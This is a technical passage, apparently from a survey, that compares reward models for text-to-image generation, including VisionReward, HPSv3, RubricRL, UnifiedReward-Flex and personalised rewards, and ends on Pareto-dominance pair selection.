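Developers could prevent some of this drift by training on the annotators' answers and the preference pairs at the same time. Xu and colleagues don't report training VisionReward this way, so nobody knows how much accuracy it loses by being trained in two separate stages.

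### Hard and soft answers

Methods such as ReFL train a generator with the gradient of the reward, so a small improvement in the image has to raise the score slightly. But if the reward comes from a VLM's hard yes/no answer to whether the hands are correct, slightly better fingers usually leave the answer and the reward unchanged. The gradient of such a reward is undefined at the point where the answer flips and zero everywhere else.

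Separately fitted weights do not prevent end-to-end training. If the answers were smooth functions of the image, the gradient of the weighted sum would be the weighted sum of their gradients, however the developers had chosen the weights. Finishing the reward model before the generator's training begins doesn't prevent it either. ReFL also keeps ImageReward frozen, which makes sense because a reward model that could change to increase the reward would learn to give every image a high score.

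A soft answer solves the problem. Before a VLM picks a word, it computes a score for each possible word. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the scores for "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" between the two is

$$p = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}),$$

which changes smoothly with the image. VisionReward already uses a soft answer for alignment, its most heavily weighted question, because VQAScore is a probability. AutoRubric-T2I's frozen judge gives soft answers to all its rules.

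Soft answers, however, give a generator the least guidance about the hands that the VLM most confidently rejects. The gradient of $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. Developers could use the difference $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$ directly, but it has no upper limit, so one question could dominate the reward. They would also have to refit the weights for soft answers, because probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as a yes under hard answers but differ by 0.4 as soft answers. Refitting takes little data, since a few hundred preference pairs already give nearly the best weights for the hard answers.

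Developers can also avoid using the reward's gradient. GRPO needs only the scores, and DPO needs only a preferred and a rejected image. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train the generator SDXL on pairs they had selected with VisionReward.

The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation needed to score the images. For that experiment, SDXL made eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, or about 505,000 images. At 61 questions per image, scoring them takes roughly 31 million answers. DPO needs these answers only once, before training starts, whereas GRPO needs answers about new images throughout training. A developer who wants only the total score can skip the questions with a weight of zero, which cuts the computation by almost half and leaves the score the same.

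### Learning the whole score from preferences

Several reward models learn their final score directly, with no separate step for fitting weights. *HPSv3* describes one without any axes. A VLM turns the image and prompt into a list of features, and a small network turns the features into a score. Training on preference pairs adjusts the VLM and the small network together.

HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is. The small network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring image 1 is an average over the possible scores:

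$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, s_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2.$$

If the means differ by 2 and there is no uncertainty, the probability is 88%. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, it falls to about 82%. Including uncertainty lets the model learn less from labels that may be mistaken, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the lighting, the hands or the fit to the prompt.

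HPSv3 asked annotators to consider aesthetics, fit to the prompt and coherence, but recorded only which image they chose. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the result. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many pairs in which one image looked better and the other fitted the prompt better. Those pairs contain the most information about how people trade off the axes.

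UnifiedReward outputs its judgments as text. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLM on about 236,000 examples of judgments about images and videos. Depending on the instruction, the model rates one image or picks the better of two. Some training examples also record whether each element of the prompt appears in the image, so the model can report missing objects. But it doesn't calculate the overall rating from these reports, and a user can't tell how much a missing object lowered the rating.

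UnifiedReward shows that training a reward model on one objective doesn't guarantee a gradient for the generator. All of its parts were trained together on the same loss, but its written rating changes in steps, like VisionReward's hard answers. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem as Xu and colleagues did, by using the reward model to select pairs for DPO.

**Joint Reward Modeling.** Yang and colleagues combine preference training with written assessments. Two output parts share one VLM: one produces a score and the other writes an assessment. The total loss is

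$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is HPSv3's preference loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ measures how well the model predicts the words of the assessment. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.7. Joint training therefore still requires a choice of weights, but here they apply to two losses instead of several axes.

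The system judges edited images, so its results may not carry over to text-to-image generation. GPT-5 wrote assessments of 200,000 training samples on points such as visual quality and whether the edit followed the instruction. The next table shows how different texts affect accuracy when the preference labels stay the same.

| Text in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2, image editing |
|---|---|---|
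| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Assessments of the wrong samples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Assessments by GPT-5 without access to the original score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Assessments by GPT-5 with access to the original score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Accurate assessments add about six points on the first benchmark and four on the second. Shuffling the assessments among the samples makes accuracy much worse than using no text, so the gain depends on the content of each image's assessment. Preference labels alone evidently leave out useful information. The table has no row for a VLM that learns the assessments first and has weights fitted afterwards, as in VisionReward, so it doesn't show whether training the two together is better.

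When Joint Reward Modeling scores an image, it runs only the part that produces the score, which makes it fast. The score is a smooth output of a network, so it has a gradient. A developer can switch the written assessment back on to investigate a result, but the score doesn't depend on it, so the assessment might criticise the background of an image that scored badly for some other reason.

### What preference training does to a VLM

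Training a VLM on preference labels can also damage it. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tests this with items that each pair one image with a correct description and an incorrect one, which may swap the attributes of two objects or give the wrong number of objects. The reward model passes if it scores the image higher with the correct description, so guessing gives 50%. The items come from existing benchmarks for counting, positions and matching attributes to objects. For VLMs without preference training, the score is the probability of "Yes" when asked whether this is a good image of the description.

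The table shows the results alongside accuracy on ImageReward's preference pairs. Winoground tests descriptions that arrange the same things differently, and WhatsUp tests positions.

| Model | Preference pairs | Visual understanding, average | Winoground | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
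| VQAScore | 56.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-2B | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-2B after training on preference pairs | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-2B after training with CrossPairs added | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 |

HPSv3 is about 10 points better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at predicting preferences and about 13 points worse at visual understanding. The Stanford team treats Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the VLM HPSv3 started from, but *HPSv3* names an earlier model, Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap may come from differences between those two VLMs. The comparison for Qwen3-2B doesn't have this problem, because the team trained that model themselves. It lost 7.0 points, and a different VLM, SmolVLM2, lost 6.7.

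The test may still exaggerate the damage. Ordinary preference pairs don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another, so a model could learn to give higher scores when descriptions are long, for example, without being penalized in training. It would then fail test items in which the incorrect description was longer, even if it recognized everything in the image correctly. Part of the 7-point drop could come from these differences between prompts.

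The team tried three ways to prevent the loss of visual understanding. Updating fewer of the VLM's parameters helped only slightly, and averaging the parameters from before and after preference training didn't help. Training the probability of "Yes" directly on preference pairs, instead of adding a new part to produce the score, preserved much more visual understanding but made the model about two points less accurate on preferences.

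The lower accuracy may be partly due to the formula. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the probabilities for two images can differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is only 0.73. The model therefore can't assign any preference a probability above 73%, however obvious the preference is. Multiplying the probability by a weight would remove this limit, as VisionReward's weight of 2.354 does for VQAScore.

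Adding a new kind of training pair, the CrossPair, worked better. Each one contains a single image with a correct and an incorrect description, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". The image's appearance can't explain the preference, as with the similar pairs that Zhou and colleagues used for LLaVA-Reward. The Stanford team built 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets of questions and descriptions and added them to 119,765 ordinary preference pairs. Visual understanding returned almost to its original level, with no loss of accuracy on preferences.

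CrossPairs resemble the test items, so this result could partly come from training on the same kind of task. The alignment part of MJ-Bench is a better check because it compares two generated images for the same prompt, so differences in scores between prompts don't affect it. CrossPairs raised accuracy there from 62.4% to 68.0%, which shows a real improvement in judging alignment.

The effect on a generator was much larger. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning and measured how well it followed prompts on GenEval. The generator reached 61.5% after 50 iterations when the reward model's training data included CrossPairs. Without CrossPairs, it fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. An automatic aesthetic rating was 6.42 in both cases. Both reward models had predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, so accuracy on preference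 pairs did not predict the difference.

This weakens the case for training VisionReward's VLM on preference labels. Such training could improve its predictions by a point or two and still make the generator worse, if the answers became less accurate. Keeping the stages separate also protects the alignment score, because VQAScore has had no preference training. However, the study didn't test VisionReward, and fine-tuning on the annotators' answers may already have weakened other abilities of its VLM.

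The Stanford team also tried something close to Joint Reward Modeling. They kept the ordinary preference pairs but used the data behind the CrossPairs for a separate language loss, such as predicting the right number when asked to count. Average visual understanding reached 82.2%, and preference accuracy fell to 65.2%. CrossPairs did better on both measures and needed no weight to balance two losses.

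### Reasoning before scoring

Some reward models now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends UnifiedReward in this way and reports that long reasoning makes the model's judgments more reliable. The benefit remains when the trained model skips the written reasoning, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that assessments can help even if the model uses them only in training.

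*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Thinking Reward Model, which works like VisionReward but writes its own checklist. For each image, it writes a rubric suited to the prompt and to possible faults in the picture. It answers yes or no to each criterion, summarises the answers under prompt alignment, visual quality and aesthetics, and then writes a score without applying fixed weights to the answers.

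The team first trained a 9-billion-parameter VLM on about 48,000 examples, 20,000 of them on image generation. A larger model had written the rubrics and judgments, and experts had checked them. The team then trained the VLM with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 preference pairs. This second stage can change everything the VLM writes, including the rubric and the yes/no answers, so here preference labels do influence the answers.

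Bai and colleagues first used a reward based on the Bradley–Terry model for this stage. This reward kept rising as the gap between the two scores grew, even when the preferred image already scored higher, so the scores of good and bad images drifted towards opposite ends of the scale. They replaced it with a reward that stops rising once the gap is large enough. The model writes eight evaluations of each image in a pair, and an evaluation of the preferred image earns a reward only if its score exceeds the other image's average by a margin, which was 0.05 for image generation. If that average is 0.60, a score of 0.62 earns nothing, while 0.66 and 0.80 earn the same reward.

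The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, excluding ties.

| Model | GenAI-Bench | MMRB2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| VLM before training | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| After learning to write rubrics and scores | 70.1 | 65.8 |
| After preference training as well | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| HPSv3 | 70.8 | 60.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 67.9 | 59.8 |

Learning to evaluate images step by step produced most of the improvement. Preference training added 1.1 and 2.1 points, so it gained at most about 21 of MMRB2's 1,000 pairs. These gains are only a rough guide to what VisionReward might gain from joint training. Bai and colleagues ranked the images in each pair by reward, so the preference labels may have come from an earlier version of the model instead of people. A larger set of human labels might have helped more.

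The results also confirm that a generator can learn from a reward that provides no gradient. The Thinking Reward Model writes its score as text, but training against it with Flow-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's score on TIIF's long prompts from 74.8 to 81.4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's from 72.8 to 76.2.

The Thinking Reward Model's written criteria are easier to follow than a bare score from HPSv3, but they don't explain the score as fully as VisionReward's weights do. In VisionReward, changing an answer from no to yes raises the score by exactly that question's weight, while in the Thinking Reward Model the effect is unknown until the model writes a new score. That model's preference stage rewards the final score and the correct format, but doesn't check whether the yes/no answers are true.

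## Whether one set of weights carries over to new prompts, generators and users

VisionReward's weights come from particular annotators' comparisons of images made for particular prompts by generators from 2023 or earlier. The right weights may differ from one prompt to the next, since a poster needs correct lettering and a mood painting does not. Newer generators make different errors from those in the training pairs. People also disagree, so weights that fit the average annotator may suit few individual users.

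### The same two images under two prompts

Suppose a generator has made two pictures of a jazz club with a sign over the door. Image A is full of atmosphere, but the letters on its sign are gibberish. Image B is flat and dull, and its sign clearly reads "BLUE NIGHT". A reward model scores them on two axes:

| | Atmosphere | Lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Image B | 0.5 | 1.0 |

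If the prompt was "a concert poster with the words BLUE NIGHT", most people would choose B. If it was "a painting of a smoky jazz club in a melancholy mood", most would choose A. With weights $w_a$ for atmosphere and $w_l$ for lettering, the difference in reward is

$$R(A) - R(B) = 0.4\,w_a - 0.8\,w_l.$$

Whatever the prompt, image A wins if the weight for atmosphere is more than twice the weight for lettering. Any fixed pair of weights therefore fails to rank the images correctly for at least one of the prompts.

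A developer could use different weights for different prompts, or keep the weights fixed and let the axis scores depend on the prompt. Suppose the lettering axis measures whether the image contains the words specified in the prompt. Both rankings are then right with both weights at 1. For the poster prompt, the scores are the same as before, and image B wins by 1.5 to 1.1. The painting prompt specifies no words, so both images score 1.0 on lettering and image A wins by 1.9 to 1.5.

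In VisionReward, only the alignment score takes the prompt into account.

Some prompts need different weights. Two prompts might both ask for the words "BLUE NIGHT", one as the title of a poster and the other on a small sign in the background of a painting. A misspelling is the same fault in both pictures, but it matters far more on the poster.

### Images from newer generators

Ba, Zhang and colleagues presented evidence in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025) that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP underrate detailed, highly aesthetic images. They argue that these models score an image as a good match when it contains the same information as the prompt. A short prompt describes little of what a detailed image shows, so the extra detail lowers the score.

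They express this by dividing the information in an image $v$ into a part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and a remainder $I(v|t)$, such as texture and atmosphere. They then approximate the CLIP score as

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v|t)\big)}}.$$

If a prompt contains 4 units of information, a plain image that shares 3 of them and adds 2 of its own gets a score of about 0.67. A richer image that shares 3.2 units and adds 6 gets about 0.53, although it matches the prompt slightly better. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, so the formula is an explanation that still needs testing.

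For the test, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, had a language model rewrite them in more detail, and made an image from each new prompt with a recent generator. They grouped each new image with the two original images, one chosen by a person and one rejected. The table shows how often each scorer ranked a pair from these sets of three in the expected order.

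| Scorer | Chosen above rejected | Detailed above chosen | Detailed above rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| Aesthetic Score | 50.9 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| The new model, ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP and ImageReward do only a little better than guessing when they compare the detailed image with the one a person chose. HPSv2 and PickScore do much better, ranking the detailed image first about three times in four, so their bias against detail is much weaker than the general claim suggests.

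Only the first column is based on human choices. In the other two, Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed image was best. That is often plausible, but someone who asked for a plain mug may not want one on a sunlit table with flowers and a cat. ICT-HP was trained on this assumption, and its perfect scores show that it learned to recognise the detailed images. On the human choices, it was about eight points less accurate than PickScore, though PickScore was trained on choices collected in the same project.

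Training results support the complaint about CLIP. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on the CLIP score lowered its average Aesthetic Score from 6.29 to 5.18. Training it on the team's own image-only model instead raised the average to 6.45.

Ba and colleagues also predict that older reward models help weak generators but harm strong ones. The results in *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) fit this prediction. Training on HPSv2 raised the GenEval scores of the two weaker generators, from 52.4 to 55.6 and from 76.2 to 80.4, but lowered those of the two stronger ones, FLUX.1-dev from 81.2 to 80.2 and Qwen-Image from 84.1 to 79.4. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, also found that training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, HPSv3 or PickScore lowered its GenEval score.

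However, HPSv2 improved all four of Feng and colleagues' generators on DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts. The two stronger generators were also diffusion or flow models, while the two weaker ones built images as a sequence of codes and learned through a different reinforcement learning method, so strength may not explain the difference in their results.

A weighted sum can work less well on a new generator for several reasons. VisionReward gives a large weight to images not being empty, which has no effect if the generator never makes empty images. The generator may also produce a new fault that none of the questions cover. And if an alignment score falls as images become richer, a regression on new pairs would give alignment a smaller weight, which would also weaken the penalty for objects that are actually missing. VisionReward may avoid this last problem because it uses VQAScore, which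 doesn't measure the similarity of image and text as CLIP does.

### RubricRL: ten criteria for each prompt

Feng and colleagues' method, RubricRL, replaces a fixed checklist with a rubric that OpenAI's model o4-mini writes for each prompt.

1. The model receives the prompt and a list of eight categories: lettering, number of objects, attributes, actions, positions, coherence of the scene, aesthetic quality and style. It writes up to ten criteria, using only the categories that apply. Feng and colleagues repeat this several times with the categories in random order and pool the results.
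2. The model picks the ten most important criteria from the pool.
3. It looks at each generated image and answers 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the reward is the average of the ten answers.

For the prompt of a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater, RubricRL's criteria include exactly one white cat, exactly one brown dog, navy and white stripes on the sweater, and a background that suits a soccer game. RubricRL includes a criterion about lettering only if the prompt calls for lettering, so it would handle the jazz club prompt correctly.

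The RubricRL paper describes a "prompt-adaptive weighting mechanism", but its formula gives every criterion the same weight of 0.1. The balance between axes comes from the instructions for step 2, which reserve six or seven of the ten criteria for fidelity to the prompt and the rest for visual quality. Fidelity therefore makes up 60% or 70% of the maximum reward under every prompt. If a prompt has no lettering or numbers to check, the model must fill the remaining fidelity criteria with others about the objects. For a prompt that asks for a mood painting, RubricRL adapts the criteria but hardly changes the total weight given to atmosphere.

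The next table compares RubricRL with the original generators and with the best of six other rewards. Two of the six, AR-GRPO and X-Omni, combine several scorers with fixed weights.

| Generator | GenEval, original | GenEval, best other reward | GenEval, RubricRL | DPG-Bench, original | DPG-Bench, best other reward | DPG-Bench, RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52.4 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
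| Phi-3 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 85.4 | 90.9 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |

RubricRL wins every comparison, by about three to six points on GenEval and by less on DPG-Bench. It had some help from the instructions for choosing criteria, which name both benchmarks and tell the model to prioritize what GenEval measures.

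Much of the gain also depends on the judge. When Feng and colleagues replaced o4-mini with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge, the Phi-3 generator reached 81.2 on GenEval instead of 84.7, barely above the 80.9 it reached with the plain CLIP score as its reward. With a 7-billion-parameter judge it reached 79.6, below the CLIP result. Criteria written for each prompt evidently do not beat a simple fixed reward when the model that applies them is weak.

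How reliable a judge is can depend on the generator. Even o4-mini miscounts intertwined bicycles and overlapping zebras, which are more common in poor images. The weakest generator's counting score fell from 25.0 to 24.7 during training, while the other three generators improved at counting.

Ten annotators checked 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts. They judged 98.1% consistent with the prompt and found an invented requirement in 0.95%. They also agreed with 94.8% of o4-mini's verdicts, although high agreement is easy to reach if most images pass most criteria. Increasing the number of criteria per prompt from four to ten raised the Phi-3 generator's GenEval score from 78.7 to 84.7, but with twelve the score was 84.3.

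### UnifiedReward-Flex: three fixed axes and some new ones

Wang and colleagues' model, UnifiedReward-Flex, compares two images for the same prompt. It always uses three anchor axes (semantic alignment, visual quality and aesthetics) and writes detailed criteria under each to suit the case. It can also add axes. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical beast, it added "Narrative & Interaction" to judge whether the picture told that story. It picks a winner on each axis and then an overall winner. The model adapts only to the prompt and the images, not to the user, although the paper's title includes the word "personalized".

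It learned to do this in two stages. Wang and colleagues first had GPT-5.2 write evaluations of 45,000 image pairs and 45,000 video pairs, and trained an existing VLM, UnifiedReward-Think, to reproduce them. In the second stage, the model wrote two evaluations of each new pair, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer the better one. If only one evaluation matched people's choice of image, it counted as better. If both did, GPT-5.2 picked the one with better reasoning, and people checked its choices. If neither did, the team dropped the pair.

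| Reward model | GenAI-Bench, images | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex after the first stage | 71.5 | 67.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex after both stages | 73.4 | 69.2 |

The most relevant comparison is with UnifiedReward-Think, which uses a fixed list of criteria. UnifiedReward-Flex scores 1.1 points higher on GenAI-Bench and 3.2 points higher on MMRB2. The improvement can't all be credited to flexible criteria, because UnifiedReward-Flex also had extra training on text written by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. The team could have separated the two effects by training a second model on evaluations that GPT-5.2 wrote with fixed criteria.

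The difference was larger when the team trained FLUX.1-dev. The generator scored 59.4 on UniGenBench before training, 68.9 after training with UnifiedReward-Think, and 74.0 after training with UnifiedReward-Flex. The training prompts came from the same benchmark project. On benchmarks not used in training, UnifiedReward-Flex's advantage over UnifiedReward-Think fell from 5.1 points to 1.4 on GenEval and 1.3 on T2I-CompBench. Training with UnifiedReward-Flex is also slower, at 143 seconds per step compared with 124 for UnifiedReward-Think and 103 for HPSv3.

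**The weights that remain.** To get a reward from comparisons, Wang and colleagues generate nine images for a prompt and compare every image with the other eight. An image's reward on an axis is the share of the others that it beats. They average these win rates over the three anchors with equal weight, and separately compute a win rate from the overall verdicts. Each of the two numbers becomes an advantage in the usual GRPO way, and the final advantage is

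$$\hat{A} = \alpha\,\hat{A}_{\text{anchors}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_{\text{overall}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

The axes that the model adds for a particular prompt can affect training only through the overall verdict, which has a weight of 0.3. Suppose an image for the poster prompt beats six of the other eight on alignment, two on visual quality and four on aesthetics. Its average win rate on the anchors is 0.5, which is the group's average when there are no ties, so its anchor advantage is zero. The overall verdict may give priority to lettering because the prompt asks for a poster, and the image may then beat six of the eight overall. If the spread of the overall win rates is 0.25, the overall advantage is 1, but the final advantage is only 0.3 because averaging the anchors equally has removed most of the adjustment to the prompt.

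Wang and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (overall verdict only) | 71.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.3 | 72.5 | 50.4 |
| 0.5 | 73.1 | 50.9 |
| 0.7 | 74.0 | 51.4 |
| 1 (anchors only) | 73.4 | 51.6 |

Letting the model do the weighing gave the worst result on both benchmarks. Averaging three fixed axes equally came within 0.6 points of the best result on one benchmark and gave the best result on the other. The criteria under these axes were still adapted to each prompt, so the results don't support using a fixed checklist. They suggest that the benefit comes from adapting the criteria, and that new axes and flexible priorities add little. Averaging three verdicts may also be less noisy than relying on one.

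The anchors also overlap, despite their separate names. In one published evaluation, the prompt is for a portrait of a smiling woman on the left of the frame, in soft, even light. The image that follows the prompt wins on alignment. It also wins on visual quality because its lighting matches the prompt, and on aesthetics because it has the requested vibrancy, although the model rates the other image's composition higher. Averaging the anchors equally would in effect count fidelity to the prompt three times in this case.

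### Users who disagree

Two people can want different things from the same prompt. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents PIGReward, a reward model whose axes depend on the user. It uses two fine-tuned vision-language models. The first writes an explanation of each of the user's past choices. The second reads these explanations, infers the axes the user seems to care about, scores two new images on each axis, and adds up the scores to pick a winner. The model needs no extra training for a new user.

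To test it, the team built PIGBench. A language model expanded each short prompt in four ways, a generator made an image from each version, and people ranked the four images by personal taste. PIGBench contains 75 user records with 5 to 15 rankings each. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting ties.

| Reward model | Sees past choices | Pick-a-Pic | PASTA | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | no | 49.8 | 65.5 | 43.4 |
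| MPS | no | 50.2 | 66.7 | 47.2 |
| UnifiedReward | no | 48.5 | 69.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 46.9 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| PIGReward | yes | 63.8 | 75.4 | 84.9 |

Lee and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that a limited set of axes is not enough to capture preferences that depend on the user. VisionReward and MPS received no information about the user, so they had to give everybody the same ranking, and the team had removed image sets on which people were unlikely to disagree. A fair comparison would include a version of VisionReward with the same questions but with weights refitted for each user.

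Scores on Pick-a-Pic were low in this test. PickScore reached 51.0% there, compared with 70.5% on its own test set from the same project. The pairs were different, but a gap that large raises doubts about how the evaluation treated the older models.

*Personalize at Test Time*, from October 2026, comes much closer to the fair comparison. Its method, PAT, keeps the axes the same for everyone and fits a personal weight for each:

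$$r_u(c,x) = \sum_k \lambda_{u,k}\, s_k(c,x),$$

where $s_k$ is the score on axis $k$ and $\lambda_{u,k}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives it. The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, as in VisionReward, but on one person's choices.

The first experiment used five synthetic users with known weights over five existing scores: CLIP score, Aesthetic Score, colourfulness, HPS and PickScore. For each user, a program labelled 200 real image pairs by choosing the image with the higher weighted sum. Half of the pairs were used to estimate the weights. On the other half, the estimated weights predicted 88.7% to 91.0% of the choices, while the best single score predicted 77.0% to 81.7%.

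This shows that 100 pairs are enough to recover five weights fairly well if preferences are a weighted sum. It can't show that people's preferences have that form, because the program made every choice using such a sum, with no errors and with weights that never changed.

The second experiment used 631 real people from Pick-a-Pic. Five scores would probably miss much of what distinguishes their tastes, so the team started from about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and colour palettes, and had a VLM label 50,000 images with them. A neural network then compressed the labels into 50 axes. For users with few recorded choices, PAT splits the weights into a shared part and a personal deviation and penalises large deviations, so the weights of a user with a dozen choices stay close to the average.

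With 50 axes, PAT predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights shared by all users. In a stricter comparison that held the axis scores fixed and changed only the weights, personal weights reached 74.7% and shared weights 65.9%. Disagreement between users therefore lowers the accuracy of a shared weighted sum by nearly nine percentage points, and personalizing the weights is enough to recover that loss.

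PAT can also steer a generator without retraining it, by adjusting the starting noise so that the finished image scores higher for the user. GPT-5.5 judged the images in place of the users, after seeing a sample of each user's choices, and preferred the personalised image to the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons. Scores for general quality barely changed, which suggests that the images moved towards individual tastes rather than simply becoming better overall.

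PAT is somewhat harder to interpret than a checklist because a network learned its 50 axes, and each one mixes many attributes. A user can't tell from weight 17 that they like muted colours.

### What fixed criteria still offer

The strongest practical argument for a weighted sum is that refitting it takes little data, since about 500 preference pairs were nearly enough for VisionReward. Refitting could also handle much of the variation between prompts. Fitting separate weights for ten kinds of prompt, such as posters, portraits and landscapes, would take about 5,000 pairs, roughly a ninth of the number used to fit VisionReward's single set.

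Refitting works only if the questions cover the faults that matter and the VLM answers them correctly. If a new generator produces a fault that no question covers, somebody has to write a question and, in VisionReward's case, annotate images to train the VLM to answer it. In systems such as RubricRL, adding a category to the instructions requires no new labels. AutoRubric-T2I also avoids most of this work by finding its own rules, and it performed about as well as fine-tuned reward models on a benchmark from another source.

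Fixed criteria are also easier to inspect. VisionReward has 61 questions, which one person can read in a few minutes. RubricRL trained on captions of 11,000 images, with ten criteria for each caption, so there are at least 110,000 criteria and people can check only a sample. UnifiedReward-Flex writes its criteria after seeing the two images, so it may judge the same image by different criteria in each of that image's eight comparisons.

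The same difference affects comparisons between versions of a generator. If one version passes VisionReward's question about distorted faces 92% of the time and the next passes it 88% of the time, the developer knows to check how the new version draws faces. Average RubricRL scores for the two versions are comparable only if the team used the same criteria and the same judge for both.

RubricRL relies on a single model, o4-mini, to write, select and apply its criteria. If o4-mini misunderstands a prompt, it can write a wrong criterion and then reward the images that satisfy it. A different model might write a different rubric for the same prompt, so developers who use a company's hosted model may have to accept different criteria when the company withdraws that version. VisionReward also depends on a VLM, but its questions stay the same if the VLM is replaced.

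Neither RubricRL nor UnifiedReward-Flex has been compared with a fixed checklist under equal conditions. For RubricRL, such a comparison would have o4-mini answer the same well-chosen questions about every image, with weights fitted to a few hundred pairs, and would train the same generator on the resulting scores. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the reported gains comes from the criteria and how much from the much stronger model that applies them.

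## Training only on images that are at least as good on every axis

An image that matches the prompt more closely, looks better and is safer than another ranks higher under any sensible set of weights. Several teams have built training methods around comparisons like this, hoping to avoid deciding how much each axis should count.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Image $x$ dominates image $y$ for prompt $c$ if it scores at least as well on every axis:

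$$a_k(c,x) \ge a_k(c,y) \quad \text{for every axis } k.$$

Strict dominance also requires $x$ to score higher on at least one axis. The Pareto front is the set of images that no other image strictly dominates. Suppose a generator makes five images for one prompt, with these invented scores:

| Image | Alignment | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
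| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A dominates B, because the two tie on quality and safety and A is better aligned. C and E both dominate D. In the other seven pairs, each image beats the other on at least one axis. For example, E beats A on alignment and quality but is less safe. The Pareto front is therefore A, C and E.

With equal weights, E ranks first with a total of 2.6, against 2.5 for A and C. If safety counts three times as much, E drops behind both. The order of A and B never changes in this way. When $x$ dominates $y$, every term of

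$$\sum_k w_k\,\big[a_k(c,x) - a_k(c,y)\big]$$

is zero or more, so no set of non-negative weights can rank $y$ higher. When neither image dominates, a developer can make either one win by putting nearly all the weight on an axis where it is better. Pairs with a dominating image are thus exactly the pairs whose order doesn't depend on the weights.

Dominance uses only the order of the scores on each axis, so it also avoids the problem of axes with different spreads. Multiplying all the safety scores by 100, for example, doesn't change which images dominate others. But a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. If A scored 0.599 on quality instead of 0.6, it would no longer dominate B, and few scorers are accurate enough to measure a difference of 0.001 reliably.

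### How MPO selects pairs

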